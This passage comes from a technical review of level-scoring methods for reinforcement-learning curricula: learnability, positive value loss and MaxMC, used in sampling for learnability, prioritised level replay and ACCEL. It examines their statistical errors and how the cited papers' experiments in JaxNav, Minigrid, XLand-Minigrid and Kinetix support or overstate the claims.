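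*LearnAlign* (2025), a method for choosing language-model training data, repeats this argument and also claims that p(1 − p) is the only smooth, symmetric, single-peaked function that meets a few natural conditions. This claim is too strong, because the square of p(1 − p) has the same general shape, and the condition that would have to exclude it, agreement with measures based on Fisher information, is too loose to do so.

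Rutherford and colleagues also argue that p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on the level. This is connected to learning because many policy-gradient methods reinforce actions in proportion to their advantage. If every attempt at a level ends the same way, every advantage is zero and the level contributes nothing to the update.

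Foster and colleagues turn this into a bound. For a small update with step size β, the improvement is approximately β times the squared length of the gradient, and they show that

improvement ≤ β × G × p(1 − p),

where G is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions. The proof assumes that the reward arrives only at the end and that certain products of gradients and advantages are uncorrelated. Since this is an upper bound, low learnability limits the improvement (unless G is large), but high learnability doesn't guarantee any. Foster and colleagues go beyond their theorem when they conclude that prioritising learnability "maximises expected policy improvement".

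### Sampling for learnability, step by step

Sampling for learnability (SFL), Rutherford and colleagues' method, alternates between testing levels and training on them. With the default settings, one cycle works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current policy for 2,000 steps on each of them, starting a new attempt whenever one ends. The policy doesn't learn from these attempts.
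3. Compute each level's success rate p and its learnability p(1 − p).
4. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability and discard the rest, including everything from the previous cycle.
5. Train for 50 updates. Each update uses 256 levels, of which half come from the 1,000 stored levels and half are new random ones. Every stored level has the same chance of selection.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

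Unlike PLR, SFL doesn't rank the stored levels or track when the agent last played them. It also spends far more experience on scoring. At 512 steps per level per update, as in JaxNav, 50 updates use about 6.6 million training steps, while the test in step 2 uses 10 million. The test still runs quickly because it computes no gradients and runs thousands of levels in parallel on a GPU. In Minigrid, the maze environment, scoring took 2.2 seconds of a 38-second cycle. With a slow simulator or a language model, testing would take a much larger share of the time.

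Rutherford and colleagues report that the defaults work well across environments, but they tuned the settings for their main experiments:

| Setting | Default | JaxNav | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels tested | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Levels kept | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Updates per cycle | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of training on stored levels | 50% | 100% | 50% |

With the defaults, SFL stores 1,000 levels, and the agent plays each one about six times per cycle on average. With the JaxNav settings, SFL stores 100 levels and the agent plays each one 128 times, so a wrongly selected level wastes much more training. The agent's success rate on a level can also change a great deal during 128 plays, but SFL doesn't update the level's score until the next cycle.

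### Errors from a limited number of attempts

With n attempts at a level, the observed success rate p̂ varies around p. On average p̂ equals p, but the average of p̂² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting gives the expected score:

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = (1 − 1/n) × p(1 − p).

With one attempt, the factor is zero, and the estimate is always zero because p̂ is either 0 or 1. Two attempts give half the true value on average, and ten give 90 per cent.

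Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this bias, and Foster and colleagues offer that correction as an option. *VCRL* (2025), another method for language models, also uses an unbiased estimate, which equals k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)) if k of n attempts succeed. The correction doesn't affect a ranking in which all levels get the same number of attempts, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. In SFL, however, the number of attempts varies. If attempts are limited to 250 steps, a run of 2,000 steps can fit 8 full-length failures or 100 successes of 20 steps each. The uncorrected formula therefore understates learnability by about 12 per cent on a level that the agent mostly fails and by 1 or 2 per cent on one that it usually solves quickly.

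Random variation does more harm than this bias. A level scores zero whenever all n attempts end the same way, which happens with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True success rate | Learnability | Zero score, 2 attempts | Zero score, 10 attempts | Zero score, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 82% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.048 | 91% | 60% | 8% |
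| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A curriculum that tests thousands of levels and keeps the few with the highest scores also selects for sampling error. Suppose all 5,000 levels have p = 0.95, and so a true learnability of 0.0475, and each gets ten attempts. The chance of three or more failures is 1.15 per cent, so about 58 levels will fail that often and score at least 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. These levels would fill more than half of a 100-level buffer. If the buffer held 1,000, the average score of the selected levels would be about 0.12, two and a half times their true learnability.

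The same thing happens when some levels are worth selecting. Suppose 100 levels have p = 0.5 and the other 4,900 have p = 0.95. With ten attempts each, about 89 of the half-solved levels score 0.21 or more, and so do about 56 of the nearly mastered ones. More than a third of the levels with scores this high are therefore nearly mastered levels that scored high by chance.

More attempts solve this problem. If a level with p = 0.95 gets 50 attempts, the chance that the agent fails at least 30 per cent of them is about one in 100 million. SFL's fixed number of steps helps, because nearly mastered levels usually have short episodes and therefore get many attempts. Hard levels get few attempts. Under the 250-step limit, a maze that the agent solves in 10 per cent of attempts gets about nine, and the chance that the agent fails all of them is roughly 40 per cent.

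A second, independent test of the selected levels would also remove most of those chosen by luck. When Rutherford and colleagues evaluate a trained agent, they find the levels on which it does worst, run it on those levels again, and report only the new results. The algorithm that selects training levels does not retest them in this way.

These errors shrink predictably as attempts accumulate, unlike the errors that partial observation causes in PVL and MaxMC.

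### Levels that depend on chance

A level decided by a fair coin has the maximum learnability of 0.25, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. More attempts don't fix this, because they only bring the estimate closer to 0.25. Training on the level also does some harm, since each update reinforces whatever actions happened to precede a lucky result.

None of the arguments for p(1 − p) covers tasks with random outcomes, such as guessing a coin flip. The best achievable success rate is 0.5, so 1 − p isn't the room for improvement. The variance comes from the coin, and the agent's choices don't affect it. In the bound of Foster and colleagues, the right-hand side can be large while the actual improvement is zero. They acknowledge the problem and give the example of asking a language model to guess a coin flip. A faulty grader that marks answers at random would have the same effect.

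ProCuRL's original formula correctly gives the coin a score of 0, because p(p* − p) = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The error comes from setting p* to 1.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict their score to "deterministic, binary-outcome" environments. In a deterministic level, repeated attempts can differ only because the policy picks actions at random. If the agent always took its most likely action, every level would have a success rate of 0 or 1 and a learnability of zero. For graded returns, Rutherford and colleagues suggest the variance of the reward over repeated plays as a possible replacement.

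Determinism doesn't fully remove the objection when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the goal is down the left corridor in one and the right corridor in the other, and the time limit allows only one try. An agent that picks a corridor at random solves each maze half the time. Both mazes get the maximum learnability score, yet no policy can average more than 50 per cent across the two. Regret has the same flaw in this example. It is 0.5 on each maze because it compares the agent with the best policy for that maze alone.

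### Unsolved levels and transfer

Learnability, like the regret proxies, does not distinguish a solvable level that the agent has never solved from an impossible one, since both score zero. Levels with a very low solve rate p score only slightly higher. A level with p = 0.01 has a learnability of 0.0099, about a fifth of the score of a nearly mastered level with p = 0.95, even though its regret is 0.99 and the mastered level's is 0.05. Learnability does worse than MaxMC on forgotten levels because it reflects only the current policy. Florensa and colleagues guarded against forgetting separately by drawing a third of their training goals from a store of earlier ones.

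Low scores for unsolved levels are partly deliberate. If the only reward is at the goal, an agent that never reaches it has no reward to learn from, so training directly on such a level would probably achieve little. The curriculum relies on the agent improving on easier levels until it begins to solve the harder ones. This depends on how skills transfer between levels, which the formula does not account for.

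Two mazes with p = 0.5 get the same score even if one teaches the agent to back out of dead ends, which helps in thousands of other mazes, and the other has an odd arrangement of walls that the agent will never meet again. Foster and colleagues similarly note that the score doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning, for instance because it resembles the test questions. The ProCuRL derivation excludes transfer by assumption, and Tzannetos and colleagues suggest studying related levels in future work.

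*Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes up that extension. According to Rutherford and colleagues, the method considers both how learnable a level is and how strongly it correlates with learnable levels from the target distribution. This requires knowing the target distribution in advance, whereas UED aims to prepare agents for unspecified levels.

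### Measured learning progress

An alternative is to measure improvement directly by testing the agent before and after training. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, use this method to reward a teacher program that proposes training environments. The student agent trains in each proposed environment for a fixed period. The teacher's reward is the sum of the student's changes in performance on a fixed set of evaluation environments, minus a penalty when the gains are uneven.

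This measure gives a coin-toss level no credit on average, and it includes transfer as far as the evaluation environments represent the skills that matter. But each value requires a full period of training, which takes so much computation that Li and colleagues train a generative model to produce synthetic examples.

Small changes are also hard to detect. It takes about 800 attempts before training and another 800 after it to detect a rise in a level's success rate from 0.50 to 0.55 at the usual threshold of two standard errors. Ten attempts are usually enough to show that the level is neither mastered nor hopeless.

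Tzannetos and colleagues tested a form of learning progress that needs little computation as a baseline. It favoured levels whose predicted value had risen since the previous step. Its mean reward was 0.46 in the point-mass task and 0.50 in the grid world, while V(1 − V) reached 0.71 in both. Because this baseline used changes in predicted value, its results don't show how well a curriculum based on measured success rates would do.

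## Scores measured against success rate

When the value function's predictions are poor, positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) can rank levels by how often the agent solves them, which is roughly the reverse of ranking them by regret. To check whether this happens in practice, Rutherford and colleagues used a trained agent to score levels with known success rates. They also measured the success rate and learnability of the levels that several curricula had stored in their buffers.

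### The JaxNav diagnostic

In JaxNav, a robot half a metre wide crosses an 11 by 11 metre map, up to 60 per cent of which can be wall. It receives 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also gains 0.25 points per metre of progress towards the goal, and loses 0.01 points per time step and 0.1 points for each step it spends very close to an obstacle. The return is therefore graded, but Rutherford and colleagues report that it follows the success rate closely.

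They looked into the scores because curricula had failed to beat random levels in a version of JaxNav with four robots. The diagnostic itself uses the version with one robot, and it has three steps:

1. Take the best-performing of the agents trained by prioritised level replay (PLR) with MaxMC as the score.
2. Run this agent on random levels for 5,000 time steps, and collect 2,500 levels whose success rates are spread evenly over ten bins between 0 and 1, which makes 250 levels per bin.
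3. Run the agent again on each of these levels, in ten parallel copies of 512 steps, and average the scores.

The third step ensures that a level's scores don't come from the same lucky or unlucky episodes that put it in its bin. The robot needs 100 steps to cover 10 metres at top speed, so each level gets about 50 attempts if episodes are about that long.

Rutherford and colleagues then plotted the scores against success rate and against reward, and computed the Pearson correlation coefficient r. This coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no linear trend.

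| Score | r with success rate | r with reward |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| PVL | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| L1 value loss | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The body of the paper describes these results cautiously, reporting no correlation between MaxMC and learnability and a "slight" one between MaxMC and success rate. PVL correlates weakly with learnability, but its values scatter so widely that mastered levels score as high as half-solved ones. The abstract of the published version states that the regret approximations "do not correlate with regret but with success rate", and that a significant part of the agent's experience therefore comes from levels it has already mastered. Another version of the abstract makes only the narrower claim that the scores fail to predict learnability.

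The word "slight" is too weak for MaxMC's coefficient of 0.61, since success rate accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in that score. For PVL, the figure is 26 per cent. The abstract is too broad in one respect, because the L1 loss, PLR's original score, has almost no linear relationship with success rate. The p-value for that relationship is small (0.0002) because the number of levels is large.

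The coefficients are also poor evidence of how closely a score tracks learnability. If levels' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, learnability rises and then falls by the same amount as success rate increases, so even a score equal to learnability would have an r of 0 with success rate. Rutherford and colleagues judge the relationship with learnability from the plots and give no coefficient for it.

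The paper's own score, learnability, is plotted beside the other two and forms an arch that peaks at a success rate of 0.5. This comparison cannot count against learnability, because the score is p(1 − p) and the horizontal axis is p, the success rate. A fairer test would estimate learnability from as few episodes as PLR uses for its scores and compare the estimates with success rates from separate attempts. PLR normally scores a level from one run of 512 steps, so its scores in training are noisier than the ten-run averages in the diagnostic.

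### From success rate to regret

Rutherford and colleagues measured success rate and reward in this experiment and inferred their conclusion about regret. This inference assumes that regret is close to 1 − p, which holds if a perfect policy would always reach the goal. The assumption fails on impossible levels, where success rate and regret are both zero. The 2,500 levels come from unfiltered random levels, so the lowest bin probably contains some impossible ones.

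Even with impossible levels included, a score that tracked regret should have had a clearly negative correlation with success rate, but the measured coefficients are 0.61 and 0.51. If all 250 levels in the lowest bin were impossible and regret were 1 − p on the other 2,250, the correlation between regret and success rate would still be about −0.46. It would be closer to −1 if the lowest bin also contained solvable levels.

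Comparing the scores with reward still requires this inference, because the best possible return also differs between levels. A longer journey earns more for progress, and a narrow passage may force the robot close to the walls. Like success rate, reward therefore measures how well the agent does but doesn't show how much better it could do.

The simplified case used earlier helps to interpret the numbers. It has a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If the agent never solves the levels in the lowest bin, and success rates are evenly spread over the rest, the expected scores have these correlations with success rate:

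| Score | Exact value predictions | Same prediction on every level | Measured in JaxNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | −0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| PVL | 0.12 | 1 | 0.51 |
| L1 value loss | 0.12 | 1 or −1 | 0.07 |

(The sign for the L1 loss depends on whether the constant prediction is below or above 0.5.)

MaxMC is close to its value for an agent that predicts the same return everywhere, and far from its value for an agent that predicts returns exactly. This supports the hypothesis of Rutherford and colleagues that poor value estimates cause the problem. They did not test it by measuring the value function's errors. PVL falls between its values for these two agents. The earlier example showed that moderate prediction errors are enough to give a mastered level the same PVL as a half-solved one, which is the pattern Rutherford and colleagues describe.

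MaxMC's coefficient of 0.61 doesn't establish that it scores mastered levels higher than half-solved ones. If the prediction were the same on every level, MaxMC would only separate levels that the agent never solves from all the others, and this alone would produce a coefficient of 0.56. The 0.61 may therefore mostly reflect the low scores of levels that the agent always fails, many of which should score low because they are impossible.

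The diagnostic also covers only one agent, taken from the best of several training runs, at one point in its training and in one environment. The agent had trained on levels that MaxMC selected, which affected the data its value function learned from. The coefficients might have been different for agents trained on random levels or agents early in training.

### The levels in the buffers

The levels in a curriculum rarely have evenly spread success rates. For the second measurement, Rutherford and colleagues computed the success rate and learnability of every level in the PLR and ACCEL buffers at each evaluation point during training. They took the mean and median across levels, then averaged these over training. They did the same for sampling for learnability (SFL), for all the random levels it tested and for those it selected. Each figure is the mean of three seeds.

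| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| SFL, all levels tested | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| SFL, levels selected | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The high success rates in the PLR and ACCEL buffers are evidence that their scores estimate regret poorly, but the buffers' low learnability is not in itself. A buffer chosen by exact regret would favour solvable levels that the agent never solves, and those have a learnability of zero. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that high-regret levels may not help the agent to learn at all. However, a buffer full of high-regret levels would have a mean success rate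 close to 0, as long as the agent still failed enough solvable levels to fill it.

#### A pool that is mostly solved

Random levels were already easy for these agents. A median success rate of 0.99, averaged over all of training, means that the agent had mastered more than half of the random levels at nearly every evaluation point. An invented pool of 5,000 levels matches the figures for SFL's random levels quite well:

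- 3,300 levels that the agent always solves
- 1,400 levels that it never solves
- 300 levels with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1

The mean success rate of this pool is 0.69 and the mean learnability is 0.01. If a score only filtered out the levels that the agent never solves, and the buffer were filled at random from the other 3,600, its mean success rate would be 0.96 and its mean learnability 0.014, about the same as in the ACCEL buffers. If never-solved levels still made up a ninth of the buffer, the figures would be 0.85 and 0.012, close to those of PLR with PVL.

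In this model, PLR's 0.85 exceeds the pool's 0.69 only because PLR leaves out levels that the agent always fails. The score doesn't need to favor mastered levels over half-solved ones to produce this difference, and exact regret would also exclude the impossible levels. The figures suggest that the scores fail to pick out the rare intermediate levels from the many mastered ones.

Even a somewhat informative score would look bad in such a pool. Suppose a buffer of 1,000 levels admits half of the 300 intermediate levels, only a quarter of the 3,300 mastered ones, and 25 never-solved ones. The mastered levels still outnumber the intermediate ones by 825 to 150, and the mean learnability is 0.025. PLR's reported 0.01 to 0.02 is slightly lower, so the real scores probably favored intermediate levels only weakly, if at all.

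The JaxNav diagnostic hides this effect because each of its bins holds the same number of levels. Eight of the ten bins cover success rates between 0.1 and 0.9, so levels in that range make up 80 per cent of the sample but about 5 per cent of the invented pool. Finding 250 levels for each of these eight bins would take more than 40,000 random levels from that pool.

The model has two weaknesses. SFL's agents produced the figures for the pool and different agents produced those for the buffers, so a given level may have been easier for one set of agents than for the other. ACCEL's buffer also contains edited levels, which the random pool doesn't represent. Rutherford and colleagues observed that ACCEL's levels tended to have the most walls, because the edits add walls over time, but involved little complicated turning.

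#### Mastered before or after selection

The agent may have had a middling success rate on a level when that level entered the buffer, and later mastered it through replay. In that case, a high success rate would partly be a sign that the curriculum had worked. SFL has an advantage here because it replaces its selected levels after every cycle.

A good score should fall once the agent has mastered the level. Rutherford and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 50 levels with the highest PVL or MaxMC scores and found that these levels also had very low learnability. This matters for training because their tuned version of PLR in JaxNav gives the score-based share of its replays to the 32 highest-scoring levels. Mastered levels can evidently keep high scores, so replay alone doesn't explain what is in the buffers.

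They also report no statistically significant correlation between the learnability of these levels and their scores. This is weaker evidence, because learnability varied little among the levels. If 8 per cent of the levels in a buffer are intermediate, as in the model that rejects only never-solved levels, a set of 50 contains about four intermediate levels.

PLR's replay rate in JaxNav is 0.5, and the standard version learns from both new and replayed levels, so half of its training takes place on new random levels. Much of the experience on mastered levels that the abstract attributes to the scores would therefore occur with any score, and it also occurs under domain randomisation.

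#### Whether SFL's 0.22 is inflated

Rutherford and colleagues don't say whether they measured the 0.22 learnability of SFL's selected levels on fresh attempts or on the attempts used to select them. If they reused the selection attempts, the selection favoured levels that scored high by luck, and 0.22 is too high.

The error is probably small. Suppose SFL keeps the 100 levels with the highest estimates from the invented pool, as it does in JaxNav. With 20 attempts per level, the selected levels would have an average estimate of 0.24 and a true average of 0.23. With only 8 attempts, the true average would be 0.22.

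Nearly mastered levels, like the 5,000 levels with a success rate of 0.95 in the earlier example, could add only slightly to the error. A pool with a mean learnability of 0.01 can contain at most about 1,050 such levels, and with ten attempts at each, the agent would fail three or more times on only about 12 of them. Even after a generous correction, SFL's selected levels have around ten times the learnability of the PLR and ACCEL buffers.

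The figure confirms that SFL's selection step works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the selected levels teach the agent more or how long they stay learnable once the agent trains on them.

### Other properties of the selected levels

Rutherford and colleagues also compared the physical features of the levels that each method chose in JaxNav. SFL's levels had slightly longer shortest paths and slightly fewer walls than PLR's, and were solvable considerably more often. On inspection, levels with high learnability tended to require a lot of turning and close manoeuvring around obstacles, which neither path length nor the number of walls measures.

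The difference in solvability is unexpected, because PVL and MaxMC should give low scores to impossible levels. That expectation depends on the goal being the only source of reward. In JaxNav, if the value function predicts a collision and the robot runs out of time instead, the return is better than predicted even when the goal is sealed off. Such a level can have a positive PVL, and also a positive MaxMC if the best attempt avoided the collision. The plot's axis for the share of solvable levels runs from 75 to 100 per cent, so at most about a quarter of any method's levels were impossible.

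A score that favours easier levels is not necessarily a bad one. In XLand-Minigrid, a grid world in which each task combines a goal with a set of rules for how objects interact, Rutherford and colleagues counted the rules in the tasks that each method selected. PLR started at the same average as random selection and drifted towards tasks with fewer rules during training. SFL's average stayed well below that of random selection throughout. If the number of rules measures difficulty, both methods favoured easier tasks than random selection did.

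### Later measurements in Kinetix

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, tracked PVL and learnability during PLR training in Kinetix, a benchmark of randomly generated physics tasks in which the agent controls motors and thrusters on bodies made of circles and polygons. They trained agents for two billion steps with five random seeds on each of three level sizes: small (up to 7 shapes and 1 joint), medium (up to 9 shapes and 2 joints) and large (up to 16 shapes and 6 joints).

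Average learnability rose during training at all three level sizes and stayed highest on small ones. PVL remained high on medium levels and especially on large ones, where learnability and the solve rate were low. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that PLR keeps prioritizing levels the agent cannot currently learn from.

This differs from the finding in JaxNav, where the buffers had low learnability because the agent had mastered most of the levels. The low solve rate on large Kinetix levels suggests that the agent fails most of them, so PVL is high where the agent does badly. The two results don't contradict each other, because PLR compares levels within one pool and never compares a small Kinetix level with a large one. A higher average PVL on large levels may just reflect a different spread of returns.

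These curves are limited evidence about the buffers for three reasons. Obando-Ceron and colleagues define the solve rate on a fixed set of hand-designed test levels, so it doesn't measure success on the levels PLR replays. They allow learnability to come from either the replay buffer or random levels, but don't say which they plotted. They also describe PVL as the signal PLR uses to prioritise levels, but list MaxMC as PLR's score in their default settings. If the runs used MaxMC, a high PVL doesn't mean a high replay priority.

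Their measurements of the value function are more informative, because Rutherford and colleagues only hypothesised that it was at fault. Obando-Ceron and colleagues computed a rank correlation between the predicted values and the returns the agent then obtained. A high correlation means that the network ranks situations correctly even if the predicted numbers are wrong. The correlation deteriorated most on large levels and less on medium ones. It was also weaker under PLR than under domain randomisation, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that replay is the cause. If the same holds in JaxNav, using a PLR-trained agent for the diagnostic made the proxies look worse than an agent trained on random levels would have.

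They then changed the learner but kept PLR's rule for choosing levels. One change limits the size of the network's weights, and the other makes the value function predict a probability for each of several return ranges instead of a single number. Together, the changes kept the rank correlation higher and more stable at all three sizes, and the agents performed better.

With a better value function, PVL fell at all three level sizes, as expected when fewer outcomes beat the predictions. Learnability stayed about the same on small levels, rose on medium ones, and fell late in training on large ones. This suggests that poor value predictions are not the only reason PLR misses learnable levels, though learnability can also fall because an improving agent masters levels it had half-solved.

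Obando-Ceron and colleagues compare the high PVL on large levels to regret stagnation, in which a curriculum keeps choosing levels whose regret the agent can no longer reduce. They do not establish that regret stagnation occurred.

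## Training runs that change only the score

A score that follows the success rate can still produce a useful curriculum. The JaxNav correlations weight all success rates equally, but prioritised level replay (PLR) mostly replays the few levels at the top of its ranking. Replaying mastered levels may also stop the agent from forgetting them. A buffer full of half-solved levels may be a poor curriculum if what the agent learns there helps little elsewhere.

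A direct test is to train agents with different scores and compare how well they perform afterwards. Isolating the effect of the score requires using the same algorithm, network, source of levels and amount of training in every run. Even then, settings that suit one score may not suit another. The comparison also needs a final test on which the trained agents differ.

### Testing agents on their worst levels

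Most earlier papers tested agents on a few mazes that researchers drew by hand. The usual set for Minigrid has eight, including labyrinths and a grid of sixteen rooms. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary, and that it doesn't test the central claim of unsupervised environment design (UED), which is that agents become robust to the worst solvable levels. They instead measure the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success:

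1. Draw 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the trained agent for ten attempts on each level.
3. Find the α per cent of levels on which it had the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate in the new attempts.

They repeat this for every random seed (a separate training run) and give the mean and standard error across seeds. The result is the average success rate over all levels when α = 100, and over the 100 levels on which that agent did worst when α = 1.

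The second run is needed because the first one tends to pick levels on which the agent was unlucky. If an agent solves every level 95 per cent of the time, for example, its worst 100 levels will have an observed success rate of about 69 per cent after ten attempts each. The second run gives the correct figure of 95 per cent. But it keeps the same levels, so if chance put some easier levels among the worst 100, the final figure is higher than the agent's true average on its worst levels.

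CVaR can distinguish methods whose average success rates are almost the same. If two agents do equally well on 99 per cent of levels, but one always fails the worst 1 per cent and the other always solves them, their average success rates differ by only one percentage point.

The hand-designed mazes are still useful alongside CVaR, because CVaR's levels come from the same random generator as the training levels, and that generator rarely builds long corridors or regular rooms. The hand-designed mazes test whether the agent can handle such structures, but there are only eight of them, so each accounts for an eighth of the result.

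### Sampling for learnability against earlier methods

Rutherford and colleagues compared sampling for learnability (SFL) with domain randomisation (DR), PLR and ACCEL. SFL trains on the levels with the highest measured p(1 − p). The comparison used ten seeds for Minigrid and single-agent JaxNav, and five for XLand-Minigrid and four-robot JaxNav.

In single-agent JaxNav, all the methods had average success rates of roughly 96 to 99 per cent. SFL had the highest success rates on the worst levels over a wide range of α, and it also led the other practical methods on the hand-designed maps. Rutherford and colleagues then averaged each method's success rate on each of the 10,000 levels over the seeds and plotted the methods against each other in heat maps. Adding up the cells gives the following numbers of levels:

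| Method | One robot: solved in under 10% of attempts | One robot: solved in over 90% | Four robots: solved in over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFL | 28 | 9,797 | 8,284 |
| DR | 179 | 9,386 | 7,096 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 91 | 9,625 | 6,843 |
| PLR with PVL | not given | not given | 6,507 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 85 | 9,459 | 4,943 |

With one robot, PLR and ACCEL beat random levels, even though their scores were poor at finding half-solved levels. The mean learnability of the levels in their buffers was only 0.01 to 0.02. SFL did better than both. The differences involve a small share of the levels, since DR and SFL both solved 9,355 of the 10,000 more than 90 per cent of the time. Monette and colleagues left single-agent JaxNav out of their experiments because its results are "highly saturated".

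With four robots, PLR did worse than training on random levels, and ACCEL did much worse. The regret proxies here are averages over the robots, while learnability is the sum of each robot's p(1 − p). SFL also had the best results on hand-designed maps with one to ten robots and on a separate sample of 100 random maps.

In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, and all of them averaged above 99 per cent success on random levels. Rutherford and colleagues report that SFL was significantly better on the CVaR test, but their heat maps show a much smaller advantage over the other curricula. SFL had a success rate above 90 per cent on 9,864 levels, compared with 9,820 to 9,848 for the versions of PLR and ACCEL and 9,643 for DR. The average success rate was below one half on five levels for ACCEL, eight for SFL and 21 for DR.

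The two results are compatible. The heat maps average results across seeds, so if each agent fails on different mazes, those failures largely disappear from the averages. The CVaR test detects them because it evaluates each agent on its own worst mazes.

SFL's lead in Minigrid also depends on how hard the levels are. Rutherford and colleagues repeated the CVaR test on random mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60. All the methods then performed very similarly, and the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL, which don't train on newly generated levels, were slightly ahead at low α. In JaxNav, SFL kept a clear lead on maps with at most 30 per cent wall. Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of steering the robot, which makes even maps with few obstacles hard.

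XLand-Minigrid leaves more room for improvement, since agents succeed in about a quarter of attempts or fewer on average. Its tasks come from a database of three million sets of rules, so ACCEL has nothing to edit, and Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL only with PLR and DR. SFL did better than both on the CVaR test and had a higher mean return on held-out tasks.

In these comparisons, SFL differs from PLR not only in its score but also in testing each level for longer, replacing its whole buffer every cycle and, in JaxNav, training only on stored levels. Any of these differences could have contributed to its lead.

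### Swapping scores inside one algorithm

Rutherford and colleagues swapped scores in both directions to separate the effect of the score from the rest of the method. They first kept SFL's procedure and replaced learnability with positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC). They tried each score with buffers of 100 and 1,000 levels in both JaxNav and Minigrid, and learnability gave the best results. All three scores had the same number of test steps, so SFL's extra testing cannot explain the difference.

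They then kept PLR and ACCEL but replaced MaxMC with learnability, computed from the episodes these methods already run on random levels. This improved the results, but SFL with learnability still outperformed every other combination, so some of SFL's lead must come from its procedure or from how the procedure and the score interact.

A likely reason is that PLR estimates learnability from fewer attempts than SFL does. If an attempt in JaxNav takes 100 steps, PLR's usual scoring run of 512 steps contains about five attempts, while SFL's 2,000 steps contain 20. If the agent solves a level 10 per cent of the time, it then has a 59 per cent chance of failing all five attempts, which gives the level a score of zero. With SFL's 20 attempts, the chance is 12 per cent.

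Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the score is "the primary limitation" of current UED methods. The swaps are good evidence that the score matters. To show that it is the primary limitation, they would also need to show that changing the score inside PLR improves performance more than switching from PLR to SFL's procedure, but they don't report the sizes of the two gains.

Tests of SFL's settings provide another kind of evidence, because some settings control how much influence the score has. By default, SFL tests 5,000 levels. If the buffer also holds 5,000, SFL stores every tested level and the score has no effect on selection. In JaxNav, results improved with a smaller buffer, with a larger share of training on stored levels, and when stored levels were chosen in decreasing order of learnability. Stronger selection should not help if the score contains no useful information.

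The same tests gave less favourable results in Minigrid. Buffers of 100 and 1,000 levels did about equally well, and training only on stored levels was slightly worse than training on an equal mix of stored and random levels. These experiments used only three seeds, so small differences between settings may be noise.

#### MaxMC against PVL

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which extends UED to curricula that choose a task and a level together, compares two regret proxies, MaxMC and PVL, inside robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL. MaxMC produced significantly better agents, whether the curriculum sampled tasks and levels independently or chose the task based on the level. The paper notes that PVL may have needed different hyperparameters, since MaxMC was the default score.

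In JaxNav with four robots, PLR also did slightly better with MaxMC than with PVL, solving 6,843 levels more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 6,507. MaxMC did better in both results even though its higher correlation with the agent's reward, 0.61 against 0.42, would make it look like the worse proxy. The correlation coefficients alone therefore don't predict which score will train the better agent.

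#### Learnability and PVL in a different algorithm

Monette and colleagues changed the score inside a third algorithm, NCC. Three of them also worked on SFL, so their results are not a fully independent check. Instead of ranking the levels in the buffer, NCC learns a probability y_i for each one. If s_i is the score of level i, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities to increase

Σ y_i s_i + τ × H(y),

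where H(y) is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when all levels are equally likely, and τ sets how much weight entropy gets. The first term moves probability towards high-scoring levels, and the second keeps it from collapsing onto a single one. For fixed scores, the best distribution makes y_i proportional to exp(s_i/τ).

In XLand-Minigrid, with ten seeds, NCC had a considerably higher solve rate than earlier methods when it used learnability, but not when it used PVL. The CVaR test gave roughly the same results. Unlike rank-based replay, NCC uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Learnability never exceeds 0.25, while the size of PVL depends on the rewards, so changing the score without adjusting τ may also change how strongly the curriculum concentrates on its top levels.

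### Changing the shape of the score

If learnability works mainly because it rejects levels that the agent always or never solves, other scoring functions that reject the same levels should work about as well. Rutherford and colleagues tested this by changing how SFL scores levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

They first moved the peak of the curve away from p = 0.5, while keeping its height at 0.25 and its value at zero for p = 0 and p = 1. They describe the curve as a piecewise quadratic. One such function, with its peak at c, is

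- 0.25 × [1 − ((p − c)/c)²] for p up to c
- 0.25 × [1 − ((p − c)/(1 − c))²] for p above c

With c = 0.5, the score is the usual p(1 − p). Of seven peaks tested between 0.2 and 0.99 in JaxNav, 0.6 gave the best results. Performance fell slightly as the peak moved higher, but was poor at 0.99.

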